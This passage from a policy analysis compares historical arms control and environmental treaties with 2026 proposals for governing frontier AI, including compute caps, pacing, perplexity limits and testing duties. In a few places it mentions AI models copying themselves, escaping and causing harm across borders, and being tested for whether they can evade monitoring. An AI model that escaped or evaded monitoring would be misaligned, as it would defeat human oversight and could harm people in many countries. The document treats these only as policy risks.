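A durable cap would therefore have to fall repeatedly, and a procedure like the ozone treaty's would let members lower it without negotiating a new text. Even that might be too slow, since adjustments to the ozone treaty normally took effect six months after notice. At a sixfold yearly rate, the computation needed for a given capability falls by more than half in that time. The ozone limits also became easier to accept as substitutes arrived, whereas each cut in a compute cap would prohibit training runs that had been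 legal the day before. A cap of 10^26 affects a few giant companies, but one of 10^24 would reach smaller firms and some publicly funded laboratories. Lowering the limit therefore weakens one argument that a cap could be adopted, which is that it affects few actors.

Scher and colleagues propose banning research that makes training more efficient, because efficiency gains weaken the cap. If the ban worked, the cap could stay where it was. Without the ban, if efficiency rose sixfold each year, a model that took 10^26 operations when they published their draft would fit under their limit of 10^24 in a little over two and a half years.

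### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026 people who build AI began asking for slower progress, mostly under the name "pacing". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause. Pacing means choosing how fast development goes, and slowing down when institutions cannot keep up. He complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, which lets opponents misrepresent what supporters want.

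The first large appeal came at the end of July, in an open letter signed by more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not propose a limit.

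In September Amodei wrote that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His two reasons were AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the Hugging Face incident. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

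*King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said publicly that they agreed. President Trump dismissed the idea, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that each company was responsible for releasing its products safely. Nvidia sells the chips that a compute cap would leave idle, though Huang would have other reasons to object.

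Heads of state and government used similar language but were less specific. At a meeting with AI executives in Scotland on 17 September, King Charles said that "we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late". Four days later, Norway and Finland launched a call, published by the Finnish president, that noted warnings that development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks". Its only limits are unspecified "capability thresholds". The next day, Guterres asked the General Assembly for "responsible pacing". Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council that week and asked for cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

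None of these appeals included a cap on training computation. Aguirre, speaking for an organisation that had called for a pause in 2023, came closest to asking for a firm stop. He wanted governments to halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI systems that improve themselves, but he did not specify a limit on computing operations.

The most specific proposal from a leading company would limit perplexity rather than compute. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower perplexity means better predictions. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers track it and promise not to cross "common limits" until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. His paper, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published OpenAI's own record to encourage others to do the same. *Interpreting a recent acceleration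 in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's figure had been improving about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years.

A compute cap weakens as training becomes more efficient, but a perplexity limit would not, because a more efficient developer would reach it sooner. Perplexity is harder to compare across companies, however. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models break words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which makes their perplexity per piece look lower. Kaplan agreed that companies should share the data, but objected that perplexity gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A limit based on perplexity alone would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be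 less safe. He would combine an index of capabilities with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants legislation that includes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks.

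In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used his group's model to estimate that the legal waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version by about two weeks if the company kept to it. Postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain, and he favours much stronger measures, including caps on research computation. The small estimated delays may help explain why a company might volunteer for a waiting period before it would accept a cap, because a waiting period delays one use of a new model and leaves the company free to train the next one.

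## What the cases have in common, and how far they allow prediction

Even without the eight predictors, one could guess that a compute cap will be hard to adopt, because no government is sponsoring one and the two countries it would burden most are the two that would have to agree. The predictors are useful only if they also explain less obvious results, such as why a conference that worked by consensus could ban blinding lasers but not landmines.

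### The cases side by side

In the table below, 2 means a predictor favoured adoption, 1 means it was mixed and 0 means it counted against adoption. Scores for past cases reflect how governments saw the situation when they decided, and the last three rows describe the situation in December 2026. On venue, 0 means one state could block the text and 1 means objectors could only weaken it. On critical states, 2 means every new member helps and 0 means the norm depends on two or three particular governments. The table omits fossil fuel divestment because investors, not states, had to adopt it.

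| Case | Harm | Fit | Clarity | Cost | Sponsor | Venue | Critical states | Timing | Agenda | Words | Law | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ban expired |
| Gas shells, 1899 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
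| CFCs, 1987 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Landmine ban, Geneva 1996 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No | No | – |
| Landmine ban, Oslo 1997 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Kyoto emission limits, 1997 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
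| Fuel subsidies, 2009 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Human decision on nuclear launch, 2024 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Partly | No | – |
| AI evaluations | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Ban on AI self-copying | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Partly | No | No | – |
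| Compute cap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | No | No | – |

Several of these scores are open to dispute. The cost of giving up landmines gets a 1, which averages countries that lost nothing with countries like Finland that lost a good deal. The cost of giving up gas shells gets a 2 based on what delegates thought in 1899, though armies valued gas highly sixteen years later. The clarity score for gas is probably influenced by hindsight. Germany's early gas attacks used a gap in the 1899 rule, which covered shells but not canisters, yet a rater in 1899 might well have called the rule clear.

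Autonomous weapons would have scored 1 on sponsor in 2020, when the campaign still had no leading state. Evaluations score 2 on cost only while companies decide for themselves what to do about a bad result. A compute cap scores 1 on clarity because inspectors can count chips but can't be sure that a given amount of computation will produce equally capable models next year. The "Yes" for compliance with the laser ban may partly reflect that armies never much wanted the weapon.

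### Which predictors separate success from failure

Total scores do not help predict outcomes. The CFC treaty, the gas ban that both sides broke in 1915 and the landmine ban that failed in Geneva turned out differently, but each scored eleven points.

Venue is the factor most closely associated with whether a proposal became binding law. Of the five proposals that a single government could block, only the ban on blinding lasers became law, and its one determined objector changed its mind because it was giving up little. The two landmine rows come closest to an experiment, because the weapon, the victims and the military arguments were the same in both. Governments failed to agree on a ban in one forum, then adopted it in another within about sixteen months. Canada also began sponsoring the ban in between, so the difference can't be attributed to venue alone.

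Compliance depends on how clear a rule is and how much states give up by following it in later years. The bans on blinding lasers and gas shells had nearly the same scores at adoption, but the laser ban held as the weapons stayed marginal, while the gas ban failed once gas became useful. The balloon ban lapsed as aircraft improved, and the landmine treaty lost members where the threat of invasion had grown. Forecasting compliance therefore requires estimating what states will give up in ten years' time, which is much harder than estimating what they give up now.

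Harm is a surprisingly poor predictor of which proposals become norms. The failed ban in Geneva has the highest harm score, while states made laws on explosive bullets, balloons and lasers when these had few victims or none. Early timing helped states adopt rules but didn't ensure that they followed them. Sponsorship seems to matter mostly at the start. Autonomous weapons and compute caps both total three points, and their scores differ mainly on sponsorship. The United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years, while no government has taken up compute caps.

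Power and interest explain only part of these patterns. States' potential losses explain a lot about which of them stayed out of these rules and which broke them. They can't explain the change between Geneva and Oslo, since states still stood to lose just as much by giving up mines.

The eight predictors also leave out reciprocity. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that armies at war keep to a limit mainly because they fear that the enemy will answer in kind. In the Second World War, Germany used poison gas extensively, but never against powers that could retaliate with it. Reciprocity would work badly for a compute cap, because by the time a government discovered a breach and resumed training, its rival might already have the stronger model.

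### An order of adoptability

The table below gives rough odds for each proposal by the end of 2029. "Declaration" means a text without legal force that at least a third of UN members endorse. "Treaty among the willing" means a binding treaty that at least twenty states sign without the United States and China. The odds are judgements, not calculations, and are included mainly so that somebody can check them.

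| Proposal | Declaration | Treaty among the willing | Treaty binding the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test advanced models | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| Ban on uncontrolled self-copying | 45% | 10% | 5% |
| Compute cap | 5% | 2% | 1% |

Testing comes first because governments are already asking for it, and because a group of willing states can benefit from it even if other states don't take part. The EU, for example, can make tests a condition of sale. A ban on AI systems copying themselves would protect almost nobody if it covered only countries that host no leading developers, so a joint American and Chinese statement would work better than a treaty. The odds in the last column are low for every proposal, partly because the current American administration, which rejects global governance of AI, stays in office until January 2029.

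A cap among willing governments is also unlikely, but for a different reason: no government wants to organise it. Most could sign one without giving anything up, just as most UN members negotiated a ban on nuclear weapons that they didn't have.

Changing one score can reorder the list. If a bad test result automatically stopped a release, the cost score for evaluations would fall from 2 to 0, and a testing treaty with the major powers would drop below the ban on self-copying. If an escaped model injured people in several countries, the harm score for self-copying would rise to 2, and a declaration against it might well overtake one on testing.

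The prospects for a cap on training runs improve only if its cost score does. A better score for harm alone would probably get caps onto the agenda but no further. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines a weaker bargain in which the United States and China declare every training run above a threshold and accept monitoring, but may train as much as they like. Each would lose some secrecy and gain warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks this could appeal to both if neither expects a temporary lead to last. A government that expects the winner of the race to stay ahead for good would have no reason to give its rival warning. The cost score therefore depends on what leaders believe about the race, and those beliefs could change even if the technology did not. If they did change, a treaty on declaring training runs might become easier to reach than one on testing, because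 counting chips is easier than judging the quality of a test.

### Too few cases, and mostly successful ones

Eight predictors with three possible scores each allow 6,561 combinations. The table has only eleven rows for past cases, and two of those cover the same campaign. No statistical method could separate the effects of eight predictors with so few cases.

The way the cases were selected is a worse problem than how few there are. All eleven past cases reached the agenda, because scholars and campaigners seldom write histories of proposals that nobody took up. The table therefore can't test which predictors get an issue onto the agenda, the stage where harm and fit are supposed to matter most. This may be why harm appears to be a poor predictor. If only proposals that address a vivid injury get a hearing, harm will look unimportant among those that do.

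A few researchers have studied issues that advocates did not adopt. In *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks*, Carpenter (2007) asked humanitarian workers in focus groups about the stigma suffered by children born of wartime rape, which had attracted little campaigning. By most of the usual tests it should have attracted more, since the victims are innocent and easy to identify. Her analysis suggests that relations across networks matter more to issue adoption than relations within any one network. A method that scores only the proposal itself would miss these relations.

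Political leaning has also shaped which campaigns scholars study. Hall and colleagues write that scholars largely ignored illiberal campaigns until recently, although one of them, CitizenGo, has 18 million members. Theories built on one side's successes may describe patterns that hold only for that side.

The best corrective among the weapons cases is Scharre and Lamberth's table of attempts at arms control from ancient India to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which includes failures. It has 44 rows, three of them ancient bans whose results are unknown. Of the other 41, six failed outright, three were short-lived and three collapsed after the Cold War. The remaining 29, about 70 per cent of the 41, had at least some success.

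Seventy per cent is far too high to use as a starting estimate for a new proposal. Nearly every row concerns a rule that states had already adopted, so the figure reflects how well adopted rules work and gives almost no information about whether proposals get adopted. The list would also miss a tacit understanding that failed in its first month, because historians would have no record of it. This could explain why all six informal or tacit arrangements on the list had some success, and it weakens the support for Scharre and Lamberth's conclusion that legal status has little bearing on results.

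Even so, the list supports some of the patterns in the smaller table. Rules that let armies keep a weapon but limited its use did poorly. Limits on submarine warfare and the 1980 rules on landmines failed, and the 1980 rules on incendiary weapons had mixed results. Complete bans did better, which fits the clarity predictor. Scharre and Lamberth also call military value the most important influence on whether states want arms control, and Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, whose earlier models they build on, broadly agree.

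A case can count as a success or a failure depending on whether success means a formal agreement or restraint in practice. The superpowers tried several times between 1978 and 1989 to negotiate limits on anti-satellite weapons, and failed. Scharre and Lamberth list the same weapons as a success, because the two sides held back without an agreement.

### Forecasts that can be checked

Predictions that scholars made before they knew the result are a fairer test. In November 2017, eight days before the first formal expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva, Horowitz and Macdonald (2017) predicted in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* that a ban would be harder to achieve than the landmine ban, and nine years later there is no treaty. They expected difficulty because nobody agreed on a definition, the weapons had no victims yet, and armies might find them very useful.

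This prediction was correct, but it was easy to get right. "Harder" has no date or probability attached, so a ban in 2023 would hardly have refuted it. Horowitz and Macdonald also missed the obstacle that mattered most in the end, the consensus rule at the UN talks in Geneva. They listed those talks among the things the new campaign shared with the successful one, but didn't discuss how the rule would affect the new campaign.

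Scharre and Lamberth anticipated the pressure on the landmine treaty fairly well. In October 2022 they wrote that countries watching the war in Ukraine might wonder whether the treaty was worth the military disadvantage. Finland, which they noted had raised the idea of leaving in 2014, gave notice of withdrawal in 2025.

The most careful test comes from climate diplomacy. Before the Paris conference of December 2015, a team of political scientists picked thirteen disputed issues and placed the possible outcomes of each on a scale from 0 to 100. They asked 38 experts to predict the results, and ran two computer models of the bargaining. One model assumed that governments trade concessions, and came in two versions. The other allowed them to coerce each other. Afterwards the team scored the final text. Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Paris*, report these average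 errors:

| Forecast | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Average of the 38 experts | 14.9 |
| Trading model, linking only related issues | 18.6 |
| Coercion model | 19.5 |
| Typical single expert | 20.8 |
| Trading model, linking all issues | 24.4 |

The researchers don't make this comparison, but their results show that guessing 50 on every issue would have missed by 18.8 points on average. That is better than the typical expert and the coercion model, and about as good as the better version of the trading model. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers built the scales around the positions that governments held, so the midpoint already contained information. Still, only the experts' pooled judgement clearly beat it, and they made their forecasts only a little more than two months ahead, when the agenda and most of the positions were public. Forecasting AI norms several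 years ahead is a good deal harder.

Sprinz and colleagues also asked twelve outside experts to score the outcome after the conference. Half replied, and their scores for the same agreement differed by more than 20 points on eight of the thirteen issues. If specialists disagree that much about a finished text, one person's ratings of a draft AI treaty deserve even less trust. The obvious remedy is to have several people rate each proposal separately and average the results.

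Forecasters can also be too pessimistic. Vermeer recalls President Kennedy's fear that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. A forecast that gives a verified compute cap a one per cent chance may likewise underestimate states' restraint.

### Do disasters lead to agreements?

Evidence from natural disasters is discouraging for the many people who think strict AI rules are impossible today but expect a "warning shot" to change that. A warning shot is an accident bad enough to frighten governments but not bad enough to be a catastrophe. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared natural hazards with changes in disaster-risk policy in 85 countries over eight years. After allowing for differences in income, it found that neither the frequency of disasters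 nor their severity, measured by the number of people killed or affected and the economic cost, was generally associated with better policy. The study covers national policy on familiar hazards, so its findings may apply less to a new danger or to treaties.

Nuclear accidents suggest that a disaster leads to a treaty when its harm crosses borders, it exposes a missing rule, and an institution has a draft ready. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 terrified Americans and changed their regulations, but it did little harm abroad and produced no treaty. Chernobyl led to two binding conventions within five months. Its fallout crossed borders at a time when no state was obliged to warn its neighbours, and an international agency had draft guidelines ready to fill that gap. Severity doesn't explain the difference, since the Fukushima accident in 2011 received the same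 top rating as Chernobyl but led to a non-binding action plan. By then, the conventions already existed.

Covid-19 was far deadlier than any of them. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted it in 2025, without the United States or the means to enforce it. They disagreed throughout about where the virus came from.

Hiroshima may be the nearest parallel to what people fear from AI. In 1946 an American report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and reactors. A study of those years, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, found that such radical proposals can win wide support, even from sceptics, but that the support can be short-lived. Governments never adopted the plan, and they did not agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968.

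AI meets some of the conditions that Chernobyl met. An escaped model can do harm across borders, and drafters already have texts on incident reporting to work from. But AI has no established agency that both Washington and Beijing trust to convene talks and draft treaties. It may also be harder to establish who is to blame than it was after Chernobyl. Within four months of the Hugging Face incident, leaders had signed two new texts, but neither was binding, which is consistent with these limits. A worse accident would probably lead to a duty to report accidents before any limit on training.

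### Where AI differs from the older cases

Private companies build AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. DuPont and its rivals also made CFCs, so private control has a precedent, but it weakens two of the predictors. The critical states predictor counts governments and so misses the dozen or so firms whose conduct matters. The cost predictor is weaker because the firm that pays for a rule is not the state that signs it. Voluntary restraint by the people doing the work has sometimes held. In the 1970s, biologists around the world paused certain gene-splicing experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. Vermeer contrasts that pause with 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies despite his country's regulations and earlier public warnings. The biologists who paused shared a view of the risk and asked for a short delay, whereas AI companies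 differ more about the risk and a delay would cost them much more.

Rapid progress in AI weakens clarity and timing. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Daley thinks there isn't time to do the same for AI. A definition that is precise when drafters write it may be out of date when states ratify it, and a score in the table above may be out of date within a year. But American industry took about forty years to adopt electricity widely after the invention of the light bulb and the dynamo. If AI spreads through armies and economies at anything like that pace, governments will have longer to act than the progress of the models suggests.

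AI's general usefulness most weakens predictions based on how much states must give up. Nearly every successful weapons ban covered something that armies could do without. Scharre and Lamberth compare banning AI to banning industrialization in the late nineteenth century, but they add that states did limit some products of industry, such as exploding bullets. This difference therefore matters much less for narrow red lines than for caps. According to the study of early nuclear policy, a country that can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. That makes it harder to find a level at which both sides would be content to stop.

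The rivalry between the United States and China weakens the sponsor and venue predictors. Middle powers could write a landmine treaty in Oslo, but changing the forum cannot bypass two governments that together host nearly all the leading AI developers. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, which is why both countries are investing heavily in it. Neither will accept a rule it expects to lose from. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar point about the environment in 2007. He estimated that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had, and would have lost from the Kyoto Protocol even if every country had complied.

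One advantage of rivalry between two powers is that only two have to agree. Washington and Moscow reached several arms treaties during the Cold War, and some of those collapsed once other powers mattered more. Verification was the usual obstacle, since inspectors who can confirm that a rival is complying can also learn its secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.
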